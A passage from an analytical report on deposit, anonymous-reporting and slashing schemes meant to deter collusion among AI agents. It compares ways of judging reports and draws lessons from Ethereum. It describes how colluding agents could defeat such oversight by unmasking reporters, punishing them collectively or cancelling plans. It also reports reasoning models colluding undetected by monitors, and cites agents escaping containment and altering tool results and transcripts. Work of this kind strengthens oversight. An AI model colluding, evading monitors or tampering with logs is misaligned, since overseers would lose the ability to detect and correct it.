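The proof that the scheme withstands this attack requires the reward to exceed the collateral plus anything else the reporter gives up, but nothing in the scheme ensures this. The manager announces D_h when agents join, and the colluders can choose their collateral afterwards. If they can identify the reporter, they can always set the collateral high enough to make reporting unprofitable, so the defence depends on keeping the reporter's identity secret.

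The secrecy comes from several cryptographic tools, including ring signatures. Each agent has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key computed from it. An ordinary digital signature is checked against one public key, which identifies the signer. To make a ring signature, the reporter combines its own private key with the public keys of all the agents, which conceals which of them signed.

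The manager catches duplicate reports using a tag called a key image, which doesn't reveal the private key it is computed from. The reporter encrypts its whole first message, including the tag and the list of public keys, so that only the manager can read it.

The reporter creates a one-time address, which is a new account controlled by a new private key. It uses this address to pay the reporting deposit and receive its reward.

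Liu and colleagues found that creating and checking a ring signature took 0.04 milliseconds on average. They also state that an adversary has only a 10% chance of identifying the reporter in their ten-agent system, a figure that follows from the number of keys in the ring. Colluders could try several other ways to identify a reporter, but Liu and colleagues don't describe testing any.

Only a few agents know about a secret plan, which narrows down who could have reported it. The evidence names all the colluders, including the reporter, so a manager that assumes the report came from an insider can ignore everyone else on the list of keys. The colluders can do the same, and each one that didn't report can also rule itself out. That leaves two suspects in a group of three and one in a pair. Breaking up a pair also takes the largest honesty deposits, so anonymity is weakest where the scheme most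 needs it.

The contents of a report can reveal who sent it. A careful ringleader could give each member a slightly different version of the plan, such as one with a different starting time, and see which version the manager acts on. Encryption protects the evidence on its way to the manager but not afterwards. An operator that has lost its deposit may reasonably ask to see the evidence, and showing it could identify the sender.

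If a report appears five minutes after a new member hears the plan, that member is the obvious suspect. A ringleader could recruit agents one at a time and wait after each to see whether a report follows.

A one-time address starts empty, and funding it from the operator's usual account would leave a public record. Liu and colleagues suggest services such as mixers but leave the details out of scope. Mixers pool many people's money so that outsiders can't match payments in with payments out. A mixer hides little if few people use it, or if an unusual sum goes in shortly before the same sum comes out.

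The manager puts the reward into a new smart contract before verifying the report. The reward is one honesty deposit for each colluder, so locking up 300 on a public blockchain would show that somebody has reported a group of three. The robots could then abandon their plan, and C would lose its reporting deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that any colluder that backs out would forfeit its collateral to the reporter. But the colluders write the rules for that collateral, and under the Colluder's contract of Dong and colleagues, everyone gets their money back if both sides break the agreement. The manager could hide the size of the group by locking up the same sum for every report.

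If the tag (the key image) leaked, colluders could demand that each member show its own key image and look for a match. The tag's secrecy depends on the manager.

Even imperfect anonymity raises the collateral that colluders need. Let x be the chance that they identify the real reporter and take its collateral. In the warehouse example, C expects to gain 200 from reporting, less x times the collateral, and makes 60 by keeping quiet, so the collateral must exceed 140/x to deter C from reporting. The table assumes that the group guesses at random among its suspects.

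| What the colluders know | Chance of picking C | Collateral needed to silence C |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five robots reported | 20% | 700 |
| One of the three colluders reported | 33% | 420 |
| One of two remaining suspects reported | 50% | 280 |
| C reported | 100% | 140 |

Liu and colleagues would place the warehouse in the top row. The second or third row is more realistic, because outsiders are unlikely to know about the plan. The colluders then need two to three times as much collateral as they would without anonymity, which might be more than some operators can raise.

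Collective punishment gets around this protection too. Suppose A, B and C each post 150 in a contract that destroys all 450 if the system takes any one of their honesty deposits. C would gain 200 by reporting but lose its 150, leaving it with 50, less than the 60 it makes by keeping quiet. The contract works without identifying who reported, so the ring signature doesn't prevent the punishment.

The colluders would also lose the 450 if the manager discovered the plan in some other way. With a 10% chance of that, each robot's expected profit falls by 15 for the collateral and 10 for the honesty deposit, from 60 to 35, so collusion is still worthwhile. Liu and colleagues consider only penalties aimed at an identified reporter. Language models in their simulations colluded more when reports weren't anonymous, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a penalty that applies even when reports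 are anonymous.

The manager could make such contracts harder to write by keeping forfeitures off the public blockchain. The colluders would then need someone they all trust to confirm that a member had lost its deposit. But honest operators could no longer check that the manager was following the rules, which was one reason for using smart contracts.

### When the same agents meet again

Dong and colleagues analyse a single task and leave repeated dealings, which favour colluders, for later work. In the cloud example, a follower that reports makes 21 once and then 2 from each later task, compared with 16 every time if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet is more profitable if the chance of another task after each one is above about 26%. If the chance is 85%, as in the repeated example discussed earlier, the client's deposit has to be about 120, instead of just over 40, to make reporting more profitable.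 A deposit of 120 is ten times what a cloud earns for the task before costs.

In *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* (2026), Wang, Ren and Song argue that repeated tasks both increase the profits from collusion and build trust between the clouds, so existing deposit schemes stop working. They give each cloud a reputation certificate instead of raising the deposits further. A smart contract updates the certificate according to the cloud's behaviour, and clients consult it when choosing whom to hire. A rational cloud stays honest if the work it could lose is worth much more than the profit from repeated collusion.

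That condition is hard to meet. With an 85% chance of another task each time, a cloud's future honest work for one client is worth about 11 in the example, while colluding earns the follower an extra 14 on the current task alone. A certificate that many clients read is a stronger deterrent, because a cloud with twenty such clients could lose about 227 in future work. Over the same expected run of tasks, colluding against one client would earn the follower about 93 extra, so the threat of exposure would outweigh the profit if the chance of exposure were above about 41%. But if the same two clouds colluded against all twenty clients, the follower's extra profit would rise to nearly 1,900, and the threat of losing 227 would no longer be enough to deter it.

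A cloud might also escape a bad reputation by changing its identity. Dong and colleagues point out this problem in a simpler scheme, where clients keep signed copies of the answers and publicly expose any cloud that cheats. Certificates have the same weakness unless a new cloud struggles to get work without one. Wang and colleagues report that their scheme was the most effective of those they compared, in both theory and experiments.

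Their other change, a public Report contract, may do more to counter collateral. It lets a cloud report attempted collusion before signing anything with the ringleader. In the earlier scheme, the follower reports first and then signs the Colluder's contract, which requires it to post collateral that the colluders can take. A reporter that never signs posts no collateral, so it has none to lose to targeted or collective punishment.

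Reporting so early makes the accusation harder to prove. If the follower refuses to take part, the collusion never happens, and a referee that repeats the computation may find two correct answers. Under the Traitor's contract, the report would then count as false. The manager in Liu and colleagues' scheme would have the same difficulty, because the predicted act would never take place. Either one would need evidence of the offer itself, such as a contract that the ringleader had already signed and funded.

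A ringleader could make that evidence scarce by using an account that nobody can trace to it. It could also demand collateral before revealing the plan. Liu and colleagues expect groups to exclude any agent that refuses to pay, so a recruit would have to report an offer it couldn't prove or lock up its money to find out more.

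## Deciding whether a report is true

The deposit calculations so far have taken the adjudicator's error rates as given. Those rates depend on how the adjudicator reaches a verdict, which it can do in five main ways.

| Method | What the adjudicator needs | What it finds out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the task | The original input, model and settings | Whether an answer is genuine | A genuine answer can be part of a corrupt deal |
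| Watching the accused | A prediction of what they will do | Whether they do it | The accused can call off the plan |
| Panel of auditors | Evidence the auditors can examine | What most of them think | Auditors can share a mistake |
| Token-holder vote | A question and published evidence | Which answer most tokens support | Voters can have money riding on the answer |
| Comparing reports | Several witnesses to one event | Whether their accounts match | Witnesses can agree on a story |

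### Recomputing the task

The referee in Dong and colleagues' scheme can rule only on work that gives the same answer every time, and language models often don't. In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (2025), researchers ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next word. Even if 921 of those answers were identical and the other 79 appeared once each, two runs would disagree about 15% of the time. A referee that treated every mismatch as cheating would then take an honest agent's deposit in at least 15% of checks.

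The cause is rounding. A chip rounds each sum it computes, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which can change the word the model chooses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the company that ran the experiment, shows that a chip repeating one multiplication of two large tables of numbers gets exactly the same result every time. The order of addition changes mainly because of the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains.

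A provider can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this with a smaller model and got 1,000 identical answers, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the loss nearer 20% and suggests recording the batch size instead, which reduces performance less and lets a checker reproduce it. When Cankaya also fixed the chip model, the software, the number format and the way the work was divided among chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts a small model's results on several Nvidia chips, so an adjudicator might not need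 to have the same chip as the accused. *Vosti* (2026) adds machine-checked proofs that batching and scheduling cannot change the result, though only for a fixed model and set-up.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system that attaches a deposit to this kind of check. They work for Eigen Labs, which is developing the system. An operator locks up a stake, runs a model on a stated type of chip, and publishes a signed and encrypted record of the request and the answer. Anyone can challenge the answer within a set time. A committee of verifiers, chosen in proportion to their own stakes, then reruns the request inside sealed hardware that keeps the data private. Each verifier votes on whether its answer matches the published one byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds say it does, the operator loses its stake.

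Alves and colleagues claim that a single honest verifier can detect fraud, but the verifiers' votes decide the case. Dishonest verifiers with just over a third of the votes can take an honest operator's stake, and those with two-thirds can protect a dishonest operator. The system therefore depends on honest verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the stake.

A match also shows only that a particular model produced a particular answer, and an accuser may need to prove more. If robot A's model offered C a share of the profits for blocking an aisle, a rerun would reproduce the offer exactly, and the comparison would reveal nothing wrong.

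Recomputation can still help by authenticating evidence. C could hand over the messages it received, and the adjudicator could rerun A's model on the recorded inputs to confirm that A wrote them. This requires A's operator to have committed in advance to a model, its settings and a log of its inputs. Cankaya points out that cheaters can conceal messages in small differences that auditors have to tolerate, and this commitment would also prevent that. But if two operators made their deal by telephone, the adjudicator would have nothing to rerun.

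When exact matching is impossible, the adjudicator can accept answers that are close enough, but the standard may have to be low. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) sets its threshold for a character-by-character match at 0.98 for agents that write code and 0.10 for agents that write prose. Answers from different companies' models scored 0.114 on average. The paper describes this average as well below the threshold, but it is above 0.10, so a typical answer from the wrong model would pass.

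*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures, over many requests, how far a provider's answers drift from those of the model it claims to run. This method could reveal a provider that habitually substitutes a cheaper model, but it is much less useful for checking a report of collusion, which usually concerns a single event.

### Watching what the accused do next

In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a report works as a prediction, which the manager checks by watching the accused.

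The false acceptance rate then depends on how unusual the predicted act is. If an honest robot stops in aisle 4 on one morning in five, a liar who predicts that it will stop there tomorrow has a 20% chance of being right. Three such independent predictions would all come true only 0.8% of the time. The manager could therefore keep ε low by refusing reports that predict common behaviour. Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that this rate is below some limit, but they don't measure it.

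The accused agents can make a true report look false by calling off their plan. If A and B learn of C's report and go ahead anyway, each would lose its honesty deposit of 100. If they cancel, each gives up only the 60 it hoped to make, and C loses its reporting deposit.

Liu and colleagues rely on the colluders' own collateral to stop them from cancelling their plan after a report, even though they argue elsewhere that anonymity makes that collateral useless. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, since the group can see who failed to turn up even if it can't see who reported. But colluders can write their rules so that nobody forfeits anything if they all agree to cancel. C, the robot that reported the plan, could refuse and demand the others' collateral, but insisting on going ahead after the others had heard about a report would reveal that it was the reporter. A group that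 never posted collateral has even less to stop it from cancelling.

A ringleader could use this tactic without knowing about a report, by making more plans than it means to carry out and canceling some at random. In the warehouse example, C gains 200 by reporting a plan that goes ahead and loses its deposit of 100 by reporting one that doesn't. If it keeps quiet, it makes 60 when the plan goes ahead and nothing otherwise. So C does better by keeping quiet if fewer than about 42% of plans go ahead. With a reporting deposit of 12, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the ringleader would have to abandon almost all its plans to silence C. This is another reason to keep reporting deposits small.

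When the predicted act doesn't happen, the agents may have cancelled their plan, or the reporter may have invented it. If the manager returned the deposit in every such case, most liars would get their money back, because the act doesn't usually happen after an invented report. To tell a cancelled plan from an invented one, the adjudicator needs evidence of the agreement itself, such as authenticated messages.

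### Panels of auditors with money at stake

Designers who don't want to rely on one manager to interpret that evidence can use a panel. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that checks the step-by-step reasoning of language models. Ordinary programs check the arithmetic, language models check routine logic, and human experts check the hardest steps. These auditors submit their votes in coded form and reveal them only after voting closes, which stops them from copying each other. A step passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it.

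A human auditor that votes with the consensus earns a reward, R. One that votes against it loses a penalty, P, with probability

p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

where r is the auditor's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. Each vote with the consensus moves r a tenth of the way towards 1, and each vote against it moves r a tenth of the way towards 0. Auditors with good records are therefore less likely to pay for a dissenting vote.

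In the worked example, R is 6, P is 8, p_max is 0.5, and honest experts are wrong 30% of the time. The original value of p_min was 0.2. A longer version of the work, also called *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), finds that this is too low to prove that malicious auditors lose money, and raises it to 0.35, which the table uses.

| Reputation | Chance of a penalty after a dissenting vote | Honest auditor's average earnings per vote | Earnings of an auditor that always dissents |
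|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.36 | −2.80 |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 3.18 | −3.40 |
| 0 | 50% | 3.00 | −4.00 |

These figures assume that the consensus is always right. Under the rule, a vote counts as incorrect if it disagrees with the consensus, so dissenters are penalized even when they are right. If four auditors make the same error, each earns 6, while the fifth earns nothing and may lose 8. Every auditor therefore does best by voting for the answer it expects to win. A group that controls the consensus earns 6 on every vote, about twice the honest average, even if its verdicts are false. The proof that malicious auditors lose money covers only those in the minority.

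The proof also assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. Suppose each auditor is a language model that approves 5% of false reports. If five auditors make mistakes independently and approval requires four votes, the panel will approve about one in 33,000 false reports. If all five run the same model and make the same mistakes, the rate could be close to 5%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing auditors from different model families.

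A weakness of human panels is that people vary and get tired. Huang and colleagues calculate that a panel of five experts has an 84.7% chance of producing the four correct votes it needs, even if each expert has a 10% chance of being malicious. But their formula gives only 39%, because each expert has a 63% chance of voting correctly (0.9 × 0.7) and at least four of the five must do so.

A panel this unreliable would accept 39% of true reports of collusion and about 7% of false ones. With the earlier reward of 4,000 and a colluder's profit of 1,000, a reporting deposit could still work, but only if it were between about 280 and 920.

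In tests on several language models, the whole system reached 72.4% accuracy, which was 4% to 18% above the alternatives, and it remained accurate when 20% of the auditors were corrupt. A related method for tracing failures in groups of agents found the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. These improvements are useful for finding faulty reasoning, but they are less reassuring as a basis for taking people's money, since the tracing method still missed the real cause in 30% of cases. Collusion may also be harder to judge than a chain of reasoning, because colluders have a motive to leave steps out of the record.

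### Votes by token holders

UMA's oracle lets anyone who holds its tokens join the panel, and it weights each vote by the voter's tokens. No single manager decides, but a voter can have a financial stake in the answer.

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a Polymarket market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States that month. They ruled that it had, although the two governments had not signed a deal. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds. UMA's approved list of proposers, introduced later that year, doesn't restrict who votes on a dispute.

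A token holder profits from voting dishonestly if it gains more from the ruling than it loses from any fall in the value of its tokens. Suppose a colluder owns tokens worth 500,000 and a bad ruling would lower their price by 2%. It would lose 10,000 on the tokens, so it would still profit from swinging the vote to save a deposit of 20,000. Larger deposits therefore give colluders more reason to buy the tokens used to vote on who keeps the deposits.

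A public vote also needs public evidence. To judge a report in Liu and colleagues' scheme, thousands of token holders would have to see details that might expose the reporter.

### Comparing the reports of several witnesses

Peer prediction, a method from economics, asks several agents about the same event and pays each according to how well its answer matches the others', so nobody has to decide what really happened. Two agents that saw the same thing tend to give the same account, so telling the truth should be the easiest way to match.

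Paying witnesses for agreeing with each other fails when collusion is rare. Suppose collusion happens on 10% of shifts and each witness judges a shift correctly 80% of the time. When a witness thinks it saw collusion, there is still about a 62% chance that another witness will say "no collusion", so it can expect to earn more by lying. The usual remedy is to pay more for matching on the rarer answer. If a match on "collusion" pays 3.85 and a match on "no collusion" pays 1.35, the witness can expect to earn 1.48 by telling the truth and 0.83 by lying.

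This works only if the witnesses can't coordinate. Honest witnesses earn an average of 1.17 under these payments, but two witnesses earn 1.35 if they agree to always say "no collusion" and 3.85 if they agree to always say "collusion".

A more elaborate rule pays 1 when two witnesses agree about the same shift and deducts 1 when their answers about two different shifts match. Witnesses that always give the same answer then earn nothing. But honest witnesses earn only about 0.06 on average, while two witnesses that say "collusion" on odd-numbered shifts and "no collusion" on even-numbered ones earn about 0.5.

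Secret deals present a more basic difficulty because only the parties witness them. Robots D and E can report the blocked aisle, but they don't know about the agreement between A, B and C that led to it. Peer prediction therefore suits visible misconduct, seen by agents that have different operators and little chance to coordinate their reports.

### Collusion without an agreement

Agents that collude tacitly make no agreement that anyone could witness. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues studied price-setting by reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models told only to maximize profit colluded tacitly to a substantial extent. Prompts meant to discourage collusion either made little difference or led to even higher prices, close to what a monopoly would charge.

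The researchers then raised or lowered prices by directly adjusting the models' internal activity. Seven language models, asked to look for signs of collusion in the agents' written reasoning, could not detect the change (the correlation was 0.025, indistinguishable from zero). An agent's stated reasons would therefore be poor evidence for or against the agent.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot use interpretability, the study of how models work inside, to regulate these agents, and can only test the agents' behaviour before they enter a market. The first conclusion seems too strong, because the judges read only the text, while the adjustment that controlled prices acted inside the model. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity might find what the judges missed.

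An adjudicator could also judge results without deciding whether agents had agreed to collude. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs received a penalty when they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. A deposit scheme could similarly make an agent lose money for any price above a limit. The adjudicator would only have to compare the price with the limit, but it would also punish sellers whose costs had risen. The limit could not be based on current prices, because colluders that raise their prices together also raise the average.

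Agents can also act alike without colluding, and Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems is distinguishing coordination from correlation. One test is to replay an episode with the agents' communication cut off. If the pattern persists, it didn't depend on their messages. If it disappears, the agents were probably coordinating, but they may have been cooperating legitimately.

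An adjudicator can't reliably tell collusion from helpful cooperation by checking whether it harmed the system's output. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, agents that monopolized tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 70.5% to as much as 73.5%, but harmed the agents they shut out. An adjudicator that looked only at total output would have judged the monopoly to be helpful cooperation.

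The scheme gives the manager little guidance on deciding whether a report is true. Its published rules pay agents to report collusion but don't explicitly prohibit it. If two robots agree to take turns in a narrow aisle, one of them could report the plan, and the prediction in its report would come true. A workable rule would list forbidden terms in advance, such as paying another agent to obstruct a third. Colluders would find deals that the list doesn't cover, but honest agents would know which agreements put their deposits at risk.

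### Who checks the adjudicator

A smart contract can't ensure that a verdict is correct. The software confiscates honesty deposits on the manager's instruction and sends them to the manager, although Liu and colleagues argue that the manager "cannot directly control fund flows" because software makes the payments.

They defend their assumption that the manager is honest by pointing out that a dishonest one could damage the system without help from colluding agents. But a manager that doesn't want to damage its own warehouse might still want an operator's deposit. It could write an anonymous report, accept it and collect the reward. Only the manager can decrypt reports, so outsiders would find this hard to detect.

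Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation. For example, the team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or the triggers for sanctions. They also suggest outside audits and periodically replacing overseers, just as regulators rotate staff who might grow too close to an industry. In a deposit scheme, the adjudicator should also earn the same fee whichever way it rules.

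An outside auditor could measure the adjudicator's error rates by planting test cases among real ones. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a similar idea for computers that run language models, sending them test requests that look the same as customers' requests. If the auditor planted 59 invented accusations and the adjudicator rejected them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that the false acceptance rate was below 5% for lies of that kind. Showing that it was below 1% would take 299 rejections in a row. The rate at which the adjudicator accepts true reports is harder to measure, because somebody has to stage conspiracies realistic enough to be a fair test.

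Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. If an independent second adjudicator must also uphold a report, a false acceptance rate of 5% falls to 0.25%, but a true acceptance rate of 80% falls to 64%. Hearing only the cases that an accused operator disputes would require fewer reviews, although a guilty operator with a large deposit at stake has a strong reason to dispute its case. The contract has to hold the money until the appeal period ends. The second adjudicator also has to see the evidence, so one more party could expose the reporter.

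## What carries over from blockchain slashing

Ethereum confiscates deposits without a panel or an appeal because it punishes only offences that leave their own proof. Some of its rules would suit AI agents, but most misconduct by agents leaves no such proof.

### How Ethereum punishes a validator

A validator is a computer that helps run the Ethereum blockchain. Its owner locks up at least 32 ETH. The validator then proposes new blocks when its turn comes, votes on blocks that others propose, and signs every proposal and vote with its private key.

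Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum* lists the offences that cost a validator part of its deposit. A validator may not propose two different blocks for the same place in the chain, or cast two different votes where the rules allow one. Each vote runs from one checkpoint in the chain to a later one, and a validator also may not cast a vote that encloses another of its own. For example, a vote from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8 encloses a vote from 5 to 6.

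The proof always consists of conflicting messages signed by the same validator. Any computer on the network can check the signatures and detect the conflict, so nobody has to judge what the owner intended. An owner who carelessly runs one key on two machines can produce the same evidence as an attacker, and then pays the same penalty.

The current penalties come from Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade that went live in May 2025. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no launch date in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

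A slashed validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.0078 ETH, and the network starts to remove it. By default, the validator that puts the evidence into a block receives a reward of the same size. The offender can't withdraw its remaining money for about 36 days, and it is fined for the votes it misses in the meantime.

Halfway through the wait, the network imposes a second penalty. It adds up the ETH held by validators slashed at around the same time, which Rated's *Slashing penalties* gives as from 18 days before the offence to 18 days after it. It then calculates that total as a percentage of all staked ETH, triples it, and takes the resulting percentage of the offender's balance.

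| Share of all staked ETH belonging to validators slashed in those 36 days | Second penalty for a validator with 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator in a million | 0.0001 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| A third or more | 32 ETH |

Validators with at least a third of the stake would have to sign conflicting votes to make the network finalize two conflicting versions of the chain, and they would lose everything they had locked up. Validators that stop voting are not slashed, but they lose money more gradually.

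Ethereum's penalty for an isolated offence is small. In a network of a million validators with 32 ETH each, a lone offender would lose about 0.07 ETH in total, mostly for missed votes. Before the Electra upgrade, the initial penalty alone was 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. Ethereum reduced that penalty when it raised the maximum stake per validator from 32 ETH to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32 of the stake, which *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* examined before the change, a validator with the new maximum stake would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake.

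Slashing is also rare. By early 2025 the network had slashed only a few hundred validators out of more than a million. This count differs slightly from the number of offences, because a few provable ones went unpunished for a time.

### Heavier penalties for joint offenders

Ethereum treats a lone fault as a probable accident and many faults at once as a probable attack. The same principle suits collusion, which takes at least two agents. It also works when ownership is unknown, because the penalty depends on the offenders' combined stake. For example, an owner with 20% of all the stake who makes the same mistake on every machine loses 60% of that stake, regardless of how many validators it is split among.

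But Ethereum's formula would be too lenient on small groups of agents. In a system of ten agents with equal deposits, two colluders hold 20% of the money and would lose 60% of their deposits. In a system of 100 agents, they would lose only 6%. A pair is the hardest group to break up with rewards, and a smaller penalty leaves less money to pay the reporter. In the earlier example, where each of two colluders makes 500 by keeping quiet, the deposit would have to rise from 500 to about 833 with ten agents and 8,333 with 100. A better rule for agents would take a small share of the deposit when one agent commits a fault alone, and the whole deposit when two or more collude.

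Agents may also fail together without colluding, because many of them run on the same model. If a faulty update made 30 of 100 agents break a rule on the same day, Ethereum's formula would take 90% of each one's deposit. An agent on a model that nobody else used would lose 3% for the same fault. The formula therefore gives operators a reason to choose different models, which Idowu and colleagues recommend as a defence against collusion, but it also makes honest operators' losses larger and harder to predict.

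A penalty that rises with the number of offenders can discourage full confessions too. A colluder that names another member increases everyone's penalty, including its own. The reward for reporting has to grow by at least as much as the reporter's own penalty, or the reporter will leave names out.

### Slowing a mass exit

The 36-day wait gives Ethereum time to count the offenders before it sets the second penalty. An agent system could likewise hold the deposit of the first colluder it catches until it has checked for others.

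Ethereum also slows down validators that leave voluntarily. They join a queue that lets out at most 256 ETH every 6.4 minutes, or about 57,600 ETH a day. If the owners of a third of 32 million ETH tried to leave at once, the last of them would wait about six months. The wait is much shorter when few validators want to leave.

This rule may suit agents better than a long lock-up for everyone. A group that colludes and then withdraws together would lengthen the queue and delay its own exit, while an honest operator leaving at a quiet time would wait very little. The colluders could leave one at a time instead, but the last to leave would have its deposit at risk for longer.

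### Burning part of the money

Ethereum effectively burns most of the money it takes through slashing, which slows growth in the supply of ETH, according to *Part 2* of Ben Edgington's book *Upgrading Ethereum* (eth2book.info). The reward for reporting is small because, as Rated puts it, reporting isn't meant to be a business, and larger rewards would encourage spam and false reports. A small reward is enough because anyone can find the evidence by comparing votes, and they don't have to give up an illicit profit to report it, as a colluder would.

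Burning forfeited money guards against self-reporting in the same way that UMA does by paying the winner only half of the loser's bond. Suppose one operator owns both the accused robot and the reporter, and the deposit is 1,000. If the reporter receives all the forfeited money, the operator gets the full 1,000 back, so the deposit does not deter it. If the system burns half and pays the reporter the rest, the operator loses 500.

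An operator that can always report its own agent first has only the burned share at risk. In the earlier base case, an agent needed about 208 at risk to deter a gain of 100. If half of every forfeiture is burned, such an operator would have to post about 417.

Ethereum introduced its initial penalty to make it somewhat costly for validators to slash themselves, according to eth2book.info, but the penalty no longer does this. Since Electra, the penalty and the reward for reporting have both been 1/4,096 of the offender's balance, so an owner whose second validator puts the evidence into a block gets the initial penalty back in full. The owner still loses money, but only through missed votes, the second penalty and the wait.

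Burning also makes it harder to reward genuine reporters. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a reporter forfeits its own deposit along with its partners', then receives the total. The table shows the effect of burning part of that total. The last column again assumes that each of two colluders makes 500 by keeping quiet.

| Share burned | Loss to a common owner per 1,000 forfeited | Deposit needed to make one of two colluders report |
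|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| 10% | 100 | 625 |
| 25% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 400 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 500 | No deposit is enough |

If the system burns half of both deposits, a reporter in a pair only gets its own deposit back. Burning half of only the partner's deposit and returning all of the reporter's solves this. A deposit of 1,000 is then enough to make one of the two report, and an operator that owns both robots still loses 500 by reporting them.

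The system could use the rest of the money to compensate victims instead of burning it, but that would reopen the loophole if the operator also owned one of the supposed victims. Another advantage of burning is that the manager gains nothing by wrongly taking a deposit.

### Misconduct that leaves no proof

A designer can make some offences by agents as easy to prove as a double vote. If every robot has to sign its bids and the jobs it accepts, two different bids from one robot in the same auction prove a breach, as do signatures accepting two jobs that take place at the same time in different places. Such rules catch agents that contradict themselves, but they usually miss colluders, because robots that agree on their bids in advance still sign only one each.

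Other evidence has to come from logs, which an agent may be able to alter. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into OpenAI agents that escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the results their tools returned. Some had also researched ways to tamper with the transcripts. A signature on such a log would prove who signed it, but not that its contents were true.

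### The agent's mistakes and the operator's money

A validator runs fixed software, so its owner can usually make it follow the rules. The operator of an AI agent has less control. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, points out that people who run agents expect them to make an occasional confident mistake, whereas standard theory assumes that participants are rational. The post suggests that designers allow for a fixed chance that an agent picks a bad action whatever the incentives.

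Suppose an agent breaks a rule by mistake 3% of the time, with the base-case deposit of 208 and the same error rates (p = 0.5 and q = 0.02). The deposit doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it costs the operator an extra 3 on average, so the operator has reason to spend up to 3 on better controls. However, if each mistake does 1,000 of damage, the expected damage is 30.

A deposit based on what a cheat would gain is thus too small to make operators prevent accidents, which may bring them no gain. The deposit would have to be about 2,083 to make the operator spend as much as the accidents cost others, and operators would need a larger surplus to post it.

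Another gap, according to the post, is that the software restraining an agent runs on the operator's computers, while the penalty is on the blockchain. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants* raises the question of whether a blockchain could also hold the agent's permissions, so that one system both limits and punishes the agent. The promises in the scheme of Hua and colleagues partly do this. The contract records a fingerprint of each rule so that the firm can't change it later, but the rule only determines who pays after a breach and doesn't block the forbidden action.

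### Disposable identities and the size of the stake

Creating many identities does little for an attacker on Ethereum, because a validator's influence depends on how much ETH it has staked. Splitting 3,200 ETH among a hundred validators doesn't give the owner more voting power. An AI agent's influence often comes from its reputation instead, and its operator can exploit a good reputation once and then start again under another name.

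*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period between doing its customers' work for a fee and stealing a share of the business they have entrusted to it. A better and longer record attracts more business. If the agent steals, it loses a stake proportional to the business it is handling, pays a fixed cost to rebuild its position and, in the main version of the model, starts again with almost no reputation.

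An agent with a good reputation has more to lose by stealing, but it can also steal more. In one example, an agent can steal 70% of the business it handles in a period or earn a 6% fee each period, and income one period away is worth 90% as much as income now. If its business stays the same, its present and future fees are worth 60% of one period's business, which is less than the 70% it could steal. When reputation changes slowly, the agents with the best reputations are therefore the most tempted to steal.

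A stake also has two opposite effects. The agent loses it by stealing, but has to keep it locked up for as long as it stays honest. Let *a* be the cost per period of tying up one unit of money, and β the value today of one unit of income next period. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake consistently reduces temptation if

a < 1 − β.

Dividing both sides by 1 − β shows why. The left side becomes a/(1 − β), the cost today of tying up one unit forever, and the right side becomes 1, the unit the agent would lose by stealing. So the condition holds when keeping a stake costs less than losing it.

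With β = 0.95, an extra stake of 100 that costs 2.5 per period has a total cost of 50. It makes stealing cost 100 more and honesty cost 50 more, so it strengthens the deterrent. If the same stake costs 7.5 per period, its total cost is 150, which can make stealing relatively more attractive, but only for agents with much more business than a newcomer.

In the second case, a larger stake weakens established agents' incentive to be honest, but they had more incentive than they needed. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation barely changes, a larger stake never makes an honest agent steal, provided that the capital cost *a* is lower than the fee rate. If any agents steal in this case, they are the ones with little business, and a larger stake reduces their number.

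This condition can fail. With a fee of 6% and a capital cost of 7.5%, the cost of a stake equal to 80% of the business would use up the whole fee. Gatta and colleagues warn that stakes this expensive might lead more agents to steal, but leave the question for later work. An operator can avoid some of the cost if the system pays interest on the stake.

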